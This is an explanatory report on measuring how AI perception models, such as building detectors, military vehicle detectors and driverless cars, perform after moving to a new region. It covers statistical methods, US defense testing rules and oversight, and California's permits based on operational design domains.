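Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, and SE is the standard error of the average. If each of the ten regions had only 100 independent labels, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of three percentage points, or a variance of 9. A developer who doesn't subtract this from the observed variance of 16 would wrongly attribute it to geography. Subtracting it leaves a τ² of 7 and narrows the interval for the eleventh region's true accuracy to about 83% to 97%.

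Prediction intervals can be wide. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its ability to rank patients by risk averaged 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model could predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

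The formulas also assume that accuracies follow a normal distribution, which cannot be strictly true because accuracy stops at 100%. With three regions and the same average and spread, the first prediction formula gives a range from 70% to 110%. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that a 95% interval covers 95% of new cases only on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. In one of their simulations with five studies, about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true values, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A buyer with one interval from five regions cannot tell what share it covers.

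Ranking the regions by performance gives a bound without assuming a normal distribution. If the ten tested regions and the new one are all drawn at random from the same set, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new region performs worse than all ten is at most 1 in 11. To lower that chance to 1 in 20, developers have to test 19 regions. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, use this principle to build prediction ranges for new environments. The ranges tend to be wide, but a little information from the new environment narrows them.

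A stronger guarantee requires testing in many more regions. Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, bound the share of new regions where a model falls short of a chosen standard. The bound allows for uncertainty about both the tested and the new regions. With 500 labels in each of ten regions, a region passes only if its measured accuracy beats the standard by about seven percentage points. Even if all ten pass, up to 55% of new regions could still fall short, at 95% confidence. If every tested region passes, that limit drops to 20% with 100 regions and 7% with 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and the true share may be far smaller.

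All of these calculations require the new region to resemble a draw from the same set as the tested ones. Najafi and colleagues state that certification is infeasible without such a link, and give the example of an app tested in Hong Kong and then released in New York. If the relief organisation picks ten districts of country B at random, the link holds by design for the districts it left out. But results from ten European countries that happened to have good labels are weak evidence about an African country, even if the prediction interval for "a new region" is narrow.

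### The worst district

The organisation will also want to know the detector's score in its worst district, but the lowest of many noisy scores makes a detector look worse than it is. If the detector is right 80% of the time in each of 20 districts, and each district gets 50 independent labels, the lowest score will average about 69%.

One safeguard is to test each group against all the others and require stronger evidence as the number of groups grows. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for groups of patients with the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 comparisons. This prevents most false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real failure in a small group.

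Looking at both ends of each district's interval also helps, as in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). In an example with two districts, the required accuracy is 80% and the bounds are the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.64 standard errors.

| District | Labels | Measured accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 25 | 72% | 57% | 87% |
| South | 400 | 76% | 72.5% | 79.5% |

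The north has the lower score, but the evidence of failure is stronger in the south, where even the upper bound falls below the requirement. The organisation should stop using the detector unaided in the south and collect more labels in the north.

When more labels are out of reach, statisticians can use data from other groups to improve each group's estimate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) models accuracy as a function of the groups' characteristics, and reports much better estimates than scoring each group separately, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But using other groups' data pulls a district's estimate towards theirs. *SureMap* (2024) notes that the simplest version, which gives every group the overall average, is biased unless all groups are equal, though it can still do well with small samples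 because its estimates vary much less. If the system really does perform worse in one district, the bias hides the failure the organisation is looking for.

When nobody knows in advance which groups to check, the method in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) searches all groups that make up at least a share α of the data for the one with the highest average error. It predicts the model's expected error from attributes such as region, year and cloud cover, then averages that prediction over the share α of cases where it is highest. The user sets α to the share of the smallest group that matters, or looks for the smallest α at which the error is still acceptable.

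They tried it on four satellite land use models that were 59% to 61% accurate on images taken up to 2013. Average loss ranked one of the older models best, while the worst-case measure ranked a CLIP-based model best. On African images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model scored 38% and the others scored 31% to 33%, so the worst-case measure had identified the best of the four without using any later images. However, 38% is still not acceptable, and the measure can only find weak groups that are present in the test data.

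### Using predictions to save labels

If the organisation mainly wants a fact about country B, such as the share of tiles that contain buildings, it can get more out of each label by also using the detector's output. Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for every tile with labels for a random few:

estimate = average prediction over all tiles + average of (label − prediction) over the labeled tiles

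Suppose the detector reports buildings in 12% of all tiles. In a random sample of 500 labeled tiles, it misses buildings in 25 and wrongly reports them in 10. The correction is (25 − 10)/500, or three percentage points, so the estimated share of tiles with buildings is 15%. Its margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for the 500 labels alone. To reach 2.3 points without the predictions, annotators would have to label more than 900 tiles.

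*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applies the method to deforestation in the Amazon. Showing that there had been any deforestation took 21 labels with the predictions and 35 without them. An interval based on the predictions alone was narrow but missed the true value. People who read a total straight off an AI-generated map make the same mistake of relying only on predictions.

The correction requires the labeled points to be a random sample. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) assumes a simple random sample. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that the points can also have unequal chances of selection if those chances are known, and that the weighted correction is then unbiased even when the prediction errors form a spatial pattern.

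The number of labels saved depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the detector's errors vary more than the labels do, adding its predictions in this way widens the margin of error. The method therefore helps least in places with a large transfer gap, where labels may also be scarce.

The same arithmetic can estimate accuracy. The tester replaces the detector's output with guesses, made without labels, about whether each prediction is right, such as the probabilities from the suitability filter. The tester then uses real labels to correct the average of those guesses. After this correction, bias in the guesses makes the accuracy estimate somewhat less precise but no longer skews it.

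### Faulty labels and reused labels

More labels reduce sampling error but do nothing about annotators who get the answer wrong. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. Thatched huts under trees may be no easier. If annotators mislabel a share *e* of tiles, independently of the detector's own mistakes, a detector with true accuracy *a* gets a measured accuracy of

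a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a detector's true accuracy is 90% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 82%. Even a perfect detector would score only 90% on those labels, so less careful labeling in the new place could by itself produce a transfer gap of several points.

Shared mistakes, by contrast, make the detector look better than it is. If both the annotators and the detector mistake round huts for haystacks, every such error counts as a success. To find out how large these effects are, the organisation can have two people label some tiles independently and send someone to check a few on the ground. Annotators who know the local buildings are worth paying for, and they should work without seeing the detector's output.

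Local labels are also valuable for training, so the organisation will be tempted to train and test on the same ones. A network fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled tiles can partly memorise them, which makes its score on those tiles a poor guide to its performance in the rest of country B. Shirota's guarantees also assume that the predictions were fixed before anyone collected the test labels. The organisation could train on 600 tiles and test on the other 400, as long as it keeps all the tiles from each village in the same set, because neighbouring tiles are nearly identical.

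Test labels used to choose the best of several versions can't also give an unbiased score for the winner, as with the 20 versions tried on country C. If all 20 are equally good, and each score has a standard error of two points on 400 independent images, the winner's score will be almost four points too high on average when the versions make unrelated mistakes. The bias is smaller when they fail on the same images.

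### Credit for a good record elsewhere

This problem is hardest for developers of automated vehicles because the failures that matter most are so rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Developers would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe, by the same calculation as the 300 clean trials.

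Other evidence can reduce that number. Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors to state only the beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Suppose assessors are 90% sure, from engineering evidence, that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers is no lower than

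0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and ε is one hundredth of it. This reaches 95% at about 69 million miles. If the assessors were only 10% sure to begin with, they would need 476 million, so the saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence.

Now the company wants to move the vehicle from City A, where it has driven those 69 million miles, to City B. The number of further miles depends on how sure the assessors are that City B is no more dangerous for the vehicle:

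| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles without a death in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt that City B is no worse than City A adds 19 million miles to the driving required in City B. At 80% confidence, City B needs more driving than City A did, because the engineering evidence applied directly to City A and applies to City B only through the belief that City B is no worse. A longer clean record in City A eventually stops reducing the requirement and even raises it, because in the least favourable case the record suggests that City A is exceptionally safe for this vehicle, which does not reduce the doubt about City B.

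*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through an example of a milder change, from winter to summer driving in one city. Adverse situations make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the assessors are 90% sure that summer is no worse. Even though the streets are the same and summer conditions are easier, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. The losses in the transfer studies are good reason to be less than 90% sure that a perception system will do no worse in a new country.

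The results in the old record also have to have been checked. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to overconfident claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Braking for nothing and failing to brake, for example, are very different errors for a monitor to make. They say somebody also has to decide afterwards what the right action would have been, which is hard when the vehicle's own braking changed what happened next. The building detector's record in country A may be even weaker, because five years without complaints is little evidence of accuracy if nobody looked for the houses it missed.

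### The cost of waiting for a test

The places with the fewest labels often have the worst maps and the greatest need, so a relief worker could reasonably object that requiring local tests delays help there. Developers of automated vehicles face a related problem. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only large-scale use can settle how safe a vehicle is, but large-scale use is hard to justify while its safety is uncertain. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of validation, sound engineering, a culture of safety and feedback after deployment.

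The objection is strong against a fixed standard such as 90% accuracy, but much weaker against testing itself. The relevant comparison is with the method country B uses now, perhaps an old paper map or volunteers' drawings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to similar principles in transport safety and medical regulation, under which a new system should be no worse than the existing one. A detector that finds 65% of houses could be much better than the current method in one country and worse in another.

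Such a comparison can also be fairly cheap, because both methods face the same houses. Suppose annotators find 200 houses in a random sample of tiles, and treat them as independent for simplicity:

| | On the old map | Missing from the old map |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the detector | 80 | 50 |
| Missed by the detector | 20 | 50 |

The detector finds 130 houses and the old map shows 100, a difference of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23. That is enough to prefer the detector for finding houses, although its detection rate is uncertain by almost seven points either way. The table also shows that using both sources would find 150. The organisation still has to compare false alarms and check that the detector, though better on average, does not perform much worse in a district that the old map covered well.

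A smaller test can rule out a bad detector. If the detector is right on only 25 of 50 randomly chosen tiles, its accuracy is very unlikely to exceed 65%. At two minutes per tile, one annotator could label 50 tiles in under two hours and 400 in about two working days. Ground visits take much longer, but the organisation can meanwhile use the untested detector to decide where volunteers should map first, since they will soon notice if a village it marked is not there.

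A local test is still worth doing where there is no existing map, although the case for skipping it is strongest there because any information may seem better than none. Without a map, a relief team knows it has to go and look, but it may drive past villages missing from a map that appears complete. The organisation should mark each district as unchecked on the map it hands out until it has labels from that district.

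## What military operational testing requires

Armed forces often develop a system with data from one part of the world and later need to use the system in another. The US Department of Defense has written rules for testing AI systems before and after such a move. The rules call for much of the evidence that the transfer studies show is needed, including tests on data the developers have never seen, but they leave the amount of evidence up to each program. Some of the rules may soon change, and the office that oversees the tests has lost many of its staff.

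### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, and mainly shows whether it meets its technical requirements. Operational testing shows whether the people who will use the system can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. Suppose an army has a detector that marks vehicles in drone video. In a developmental test, engineers might measure its recall on 5,000 labeled frames. In an operational test, a trained crew would fly the drone on a realistic mission, with an ordinary radio link, and search for vehicles that another unit had tried to hide. A detector can do well in the first test and fail the second, for example because it raises so many false alarms that the crew ignores them.

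*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the Department of Defense's general rules for operational tests. Testers must use trained operators and a version of the system that represents the one troops will receive. They must test it in the "full spectrum of natural and man-made environments", including relevant extremes. If the army intends to use the vehicle detector worldwide, its testers cannot test it only in the desert where the training flights took place.

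Test agencies within the armed services plan and run the tests. A separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), monitors the programs on its oversight list and reports on them independently. The people who build or buy a weapon have a budget and a deadline to meet, which gives them a reason to prefer an easy test. Congress created DOT&E by law in 1983, so a defense secretary can shrink the office but cannot abolish it without Congress.

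Under the instruction, operational testers should reuse data from contractor and developmental tests where the data are good enough, but they must check again whether later changes to hardware or software have made the old data unreliable. A change of location can also make old data unreliable, as in the example of the automated vehicle that moved from City A to City B.

In 2025 the department also issued guidebooks on the developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They advise program staff and are not binding as an instruction is, but they could matter a good deal for geographic shift, because engineers who discover early that a detector fails in snow can still collect snowy training data. The instruction makes the same point about realism in general, stating that problems are cheaper and easier to fix when testers find them early.

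### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies these rules to systems that learn from data. Each program needs a plan for four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Source of the data | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the model | Real or synthetic data for the intended application | Yes |
| Validation | Tune the model | Same population as the training data | Yes |
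| Test | Assess the finished model | May be the same population again | Yes |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operations | Realistic scenarios, with familiar and unfamiliar cases | No |

"Validation" has its machine learning sense here. The manual allows engineers to take the first three datasets from a random split of the same desert flights, but it also requires the fourth, which must include out-of-distribution cases, or examples unlike the training data. If that set is well made, it should cause trouble for an experimental targeting program like the one in the 2021 Air Force test, which gave wrong answers with high confidence after the sensor and viewing angle changed.

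Testers withhold the independent test set so that developers cannot tune their model to it. The program manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The test set should grow until it covers the relevant conditions with statistical significance. Most of the published transfer studies had weaker safeguards, since the researchers usually held both the model and the test data.

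However, the rule that the independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three sets does not exclude near-copies like those that inflated the online mapping scores. The manual also requires unfamiliar cases, so a program cannot use only near-copies, but it does not specify what has to be unfamiliar. A program could meet this requirement by adding fog, new camouflage and a faulty camera at its home training range, without ever testing another region. Testers can avoid this by holding out whole regions and reporting each region's score separately.

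An army can seldom photograph enemy vehicles in enemy territory before a war, or find out afterwards what was under every camouflage net, so simulated images may be the best evidence available. But the people who build a simulator can include only the differences they know about, and a detector may fail because of others. The manual requires test plans to identify which data are real and which are synthetic, and to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment. One check is to run the detector on real and simulated images of a place where both exist. If it finds 80% of vehicles in simulated snow but 35% in real snow, its scores on simulated snow elsewhere are weak evidence of how it would perform in real snow.

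### How closely the test resembles the operation

Before testing, the agencies must define what would make a test adequate. The manual gives two examples of suitable measures: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in the operational environment.

A small example shows how the second measure can reveal a missing region. Suppose the army expects to use its detector in five regions, four seasons and three kinds of ground cover, with two sensors. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 full combinations. The number of pairs of conditions, such as winter with forest or region 3 with the infrared sensor, is

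5×4 + 5×3 + 5×2 + 4×3 + 4×2 + 3×2 = 71

A test set from a single region can contain at most 35 of these pairs, or 49%, however many frames it has. Anyone with a list of where and when the frames were taken can calculate this before labeling any vehicles.

Testing all 120 combinations with 100 independent labels each would take 12,000 labels, and the margin of error for any one combination would still be about ten percentage points. Combinatorial testing, which the manual lists among suitable modern methods, can reduce the work. Twenty carefully chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once, which would take 2,000 labels at 100 per combination. However, they may miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as one that occurs only when the infrared sensor views snowy forest.

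Neither measure comes with a minimum value, and both describe only the images, not their correct labels. They would not show that a truck model common among soldiers in one country belongs mostly to farmers in another. Testers can find this kind of difference, called concept shift, only if the people who label the independent test set know the region.

### A reason to expect success everywhere else

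No program can test a system everywhere troops might go, so the manual requires testers to define the whole operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across it. In Reynolds's terms, the rationale has to justify the projection from tested places to untested ones.

For the vehicle detector, the argument might be that recall was between 74% and 79% in forests in three regions that supplied no training data. Region 4 has similar trees and the same types of vehicle, so recall there should be similar. A reviewer can examine each step, and might object that region 4 has snow for half the year while all the tests took place in summer. This argument is the most useful of the manual's requirements for a change of place, because without it a program could report a good average and leave commanders to assume that it applied everywhere.

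The manual does not specify how good the rationale has to be. It sets no number of sites and no pass mark, and refers to performance requirements that each program sets for itself. A universal pass mark would make little sense, because a tool that suggests where an analyst should look can miss a fifth of all vehicles and still be useful, while a weapon that misidentified a fifth of its targets would be disastrous. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), accordingly ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended attack. It also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

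A minimum number of regions would be easier to justify than a pass mark, because uncertainty about how a system will perform in a new region depends on how many others it has been tested in, whatever its purpose. The manual sets no minimum, so one program could comply after testing in two regions and another after testing in twenty. Outsiders would need to see the test plans to know how many regions each program had used.

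Because some errors will remain, testers must also examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also test the model as installed, since engineers may have compressed it to run on a drone's small computer. If the compressed version loses accuracy mainly on faint or unusual vehicles, the loss could be small at home but large abroad.

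### When a fielded system moves

Testing continues after troops receive the system. The manual requires a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require new tests, and the program manager must set the criteria that trigger those tests. The test organisations must enable quick detection of data drift and support automatic alerts or a return to an earlier software version.

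Drift monitors usually have no labels, so they miss the same kinds of errors as the other label-free methods. They are also the wrong tool for a planned move, because the change in environment is known in advance. If the army orders its drones from the desert to a northern forest, the order itself should trigger a test. The manual allows a program to make such an order one of its criteria but does not require it.

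Directive 3000.09 has stricter rules for weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous one as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through "rigorous" and realistic testing so that they work as expected in realistic environments against enemies who adapt. This applies however the department buys the weapon and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the operational environment that require more testing, and commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with how they were tested.

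Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A new version needs a new review if its intended environment is so substantially different that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Whether a move from desert to forest requires a new review therefore depends on how broadly the officials worded the first approval. If they approved the weapon for "open terrain", a forest is clearly not covered. If they approved it for worldwide use based on desert tests, the move would probably need no new review, although the duty to monitor the environment and retest would remain.

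The directive exempts several kinds of weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not remove the separate requirement to test them realistically.

### Systems that fall outside

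The directive does not apply to unarmed drones or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a drone that only finds vehicles, even if a crew elsewhere fires at whatever the drone reports. The manual matters more for such a system, but it also has an important exclusion.

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department planned to extend it once test procedures for those had matured, which was reasonable in December 2024 because a rule is of little use if nobody knows how to follow it. But the armed forces did not wait for the procedures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and that the US military has used AI in this way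 in the war with Iran.

Because of the exclusion, two systems with the same job can face different rules. The manual covers a conventional detector that marks vehicles in a drone image, but not a vision-language model that names the vehicles in a written description of the same image. The general instruction on operational testing still applies to the vision-language model, but no specific rule requires testing it on withheld, unfamiliar data. Such testing may be more necessary for this model, because hardly anyone outside the company that trained it knows which regions its training images came from.

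NOTUS also describes a US strike on an Iranian girls' school that had been labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The account does not establish that an AI system caused the mistake, and the case does not involve geographic domain shift. It does illustrate a limit of image tests, because a system can interpret a picture of a building correctly while the database entry for the building's purpose is years out of date. Operational testing should catch more such errors than testing the model alone, because it includes the databases and people used with the model.

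### Project Maven

The best-known American example of military image recognition is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions.

These figures are often useful as a warning, but they do not measure a transfer gap, because they compare people with software, and good conditions with bad ones, rather than one theater (region of operations) with another. Without the number of images and the false-alarm rate, it is also hard to judge how precise or how serious they are. They are also old. A system retrained since 2024 could be much better, and only a new test could show by how much.

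Even so, weather alone can make accuracy vary by location. If such a system were moved to a theater where bad weather is more common, its average accuracy would fall, even though it performed the same as before in each kind of weather.

The comparison with analysts also shows why operational tests include the users. Suppose the 84% and 60% are the shares of vehicles that analysts and Maven find on their own. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of vehicles and find about 94%. If Maven finds only vehicles that the analysts would have found anyway, the team stays at 84%, and Maven's benefit is speed. Analysts could even do worse than 84% if they trust the software too much and stop searching where it reports nothing. Testers can't tell from separate scores which of these outcomes will occur, so they have to test the analysts and software together.

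Whether analysts catch the software's errors may depend on the theater. In a familiar desert, they may know from experience when to overrule it. After a move, the terrain is new to both the analysts and the software, and both may mistake the same rocks for vehicles.

### Which rules still apply

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether a new version has since replaced the 2023 text.

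The status of the 2024 manual is also uncertain. The memorandum directed the defense secretary to bring all relevant policies into line with it, which could include the manual and the instruction. It also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, some of which may be classified. Anyone who must comply with these rules should check the department's directives website for the current versions.

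Testing rules can also lose some of their effect while remaining in force. The department's January 2026 AI strategy created a power to waive testing rules that do not come from statute. The requirement for a withheld test set with unfamiliar cases is in a manual, and the duty to monitor a weapon's environment is in a directive, so both could in principle be waived. The independent test office is better protected because it is established by statute, but the statute does not specify how to test a neural network in a new region.

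Vendors may also have less say over where the department uses their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave instructions on 9 January to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A vendor that had tested its model in only one kind of terrain might then be unable to restrict its use to that terrain by contract, which would leave the department's own tests as the main safeguard.

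### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programs on its list in 2025.

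The loss of expertise matters most for AI. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A reviewer without a background in machine learning could easily accept a test set as independent because it shares no images with the training data, and not notice that both come from the same valley. The work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

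GAO's evidence on the risk of hidden faults comes from interviews with staff whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and the published summary includes no example of a weapon that reached troops with such a fault. But hidden faults are hard to count, and these staff are the most likely to know which checks they no longer have time to do.

Some programs may also escape scrutiny. Staff were concerned that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. DOT&E had reduced the number of programs on its oversight list in 2025, and GAO asked whether explicit rules were needed to ensure oversight of middle-tier and classified programs. Under Manual 5000.101, DOT&E approves exceptions for systems on that list, so a program that leaves the list no longer needs DOT&E's approval for exceptions.

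The Pentagon has also withdrawn test reports that used to be public. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who learns that a detector fails in snow knows when to move. But secrecy often prevents researchers and allied governments from finding out how many regions a system passed testing in.

### Speed against testing

The administration argues for moving faster on the grounds that delay also leads to deaths. According to the White House memorandum, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying their own systems. The administration also argues in the memorandum that AI can protect troops and make attacks precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular system, each month it spends in testing leaves soldiers and civilians without that protection. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be out of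 date within six months because the technology changes so quickly.

The memorandum still calls for "rigorous" evaluation and, if Congress provides the money, a national test range for AI. It also requires systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A detector that works only in the region where its developers trained it would plainly fail this requirement.

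Critics worry about the effects of a short deadline for the new rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine veteran, asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, and that an enemy might therefore provoke one by deceiving a hastily fielded system. These warnings give military as well as humanitarian reasons for testing, because losing access to bases can offset any military advantage a weapon provides.

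Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability because the weapons are its own, but he also saw an opportunity for Congress to protect human judgment in law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would do some of this and would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The waiver in the January strategy could not override statutory rules, though such rules would be slower to change when test methods improve.

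The two sides disagree less about a quick test in the new theater than about the full process of review and approval. A unit that has just arrived can park its own vehicles at scattered sites in the local terrain, fly the drone over them and count how many the detector finds. It knows the right answers because it put the vehicles there. Suppose the detector should find 80% of them, and the vehicles are far enough apart to count as independent. The table gives the chance that the detector passes two such tests:

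| True share of vehicles found | At least 13 found out of 20 | At least 71 found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 60% | 42% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

A test with 20 vehicles is enough to expose a collapse like the one reported for Maven in bad conditions, and a unit could complete it in a few days. However, the unit would miss a drop from 80% to 60% more than two times in five. If it moved the same vehicles around to get 100 placements, it would almost certainly detect the drop.

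A test on 100 parked vehicles does not measure how well the system detects enemy vehicles that look different or are hidden by camouflage the unit has never seen. The unit also has to count false alarms separately. These limits may be acceptable for a tool that helps analysts search, while fuller tests continue. For a weapon that selects its own targets, it matters more how often the weapon attacks something it should not, which this test cannot measure. As with other rare failures, measuring that rate could take thousands of independent encounters in conditions like those of the new theater.

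## How civil rules treat a move to a new place

The Pentagon lets each program decide whether a move requires new tests. California is stricter with driverless cars, and a company must get an amended permit before deploying them in another part of the state. The permit covers an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, including places, roads, weather and light. The rule's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how well the ODD describes what the cars' cameras and lidar will encounter.

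### What an operational design domain contains

The driverless-taxi company Waymo described its California domain in an application to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) lists these conditions:

| Item | What the domain includes |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots |
| Speed | All speed limits |
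| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | The parts of Northern and Southern California marked on two maps |

In November 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved additional areas for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. Apart from the areas, Waymo's description was the same as the one the DMV had approved in March.

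Waymo can also narrow its operations from day to day, for example in certain weather or around certain road features, so the limits in force may be much tighter than the approved ones. Its approved domain includes all rain. Even so, the company suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

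### How a car detects that it has left its domain

Limits on place and time are easy to check, because the software can compare the car's position with a stored map and read a clock. Weather and road conditions are harder, because the car has to recognise them from sensor data, perhaps with help from forecasts. A perception system trained on little data from snowy conditions may also be bad at detecting that snow covers the road.

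California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain. Companies must also describe how a car identifies weather that should make it stop, and what it does next. It might leave the traffic lanes and stop, either on its own or when a remote worker tells it to. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition.

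The car has to recognise a hazard early enough to stop. Suppose it needs one second to identify the hazard and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. It needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 58 metres from 40 miles per hour. If it can recognise floodwater only from 40 metres away, it will stop in time at the lower speed but drive into the water at the higher one.

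Better sensors do not help when the description omits a feature, because the car has no instruction to stop for that feature and may drive on with full confidence.

### Two cities that fit the same description

Suppose a company developed its perception model in City A and wants to enter City B. The figures are invented, but the comparison shows how little the description may reveal:

| | City A | City B |
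|---|---|---|
| Road types, speeds, weather and hours | Within the domain | Within the domain |
| Traffic lights | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Most common bus | Full-size bus | Minibus |
| Traffic lights the model reads correctly | 99.9% | 97% |

If a car passes 20 traffic lights per trip and the errors are independent, the model misreads at least one light on 2% of trips in City A and 46% in City B. A real car looks at each light many times and may know its position from a map, so most misreadings need not cause an accident. But a reader could not predict the difference between the cities from the description. The model could also misclassify the minibuses, just as the European street-scene model usually classified African buses as cars.

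The company could add the orientation of traffic lights to its description once it knew that this mattered. But nobody can list every feature a neural network depends on, and a feature missing from the description can also be missing from the tests. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers specify driving datasets by country, weather, light and type of road, and build test sets to cover various domains. A test set built only from the first row of the table might contain no horizontal traffic lights. Specifying the country as well helps to fill such gaps.

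### From first maps to paying passengers

Waymo enters a new city in stages. Waymo (2026) announced in October that people would begin driving its cars in Toronto and mapping the streets in detail. Trained specialists will then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. The company hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

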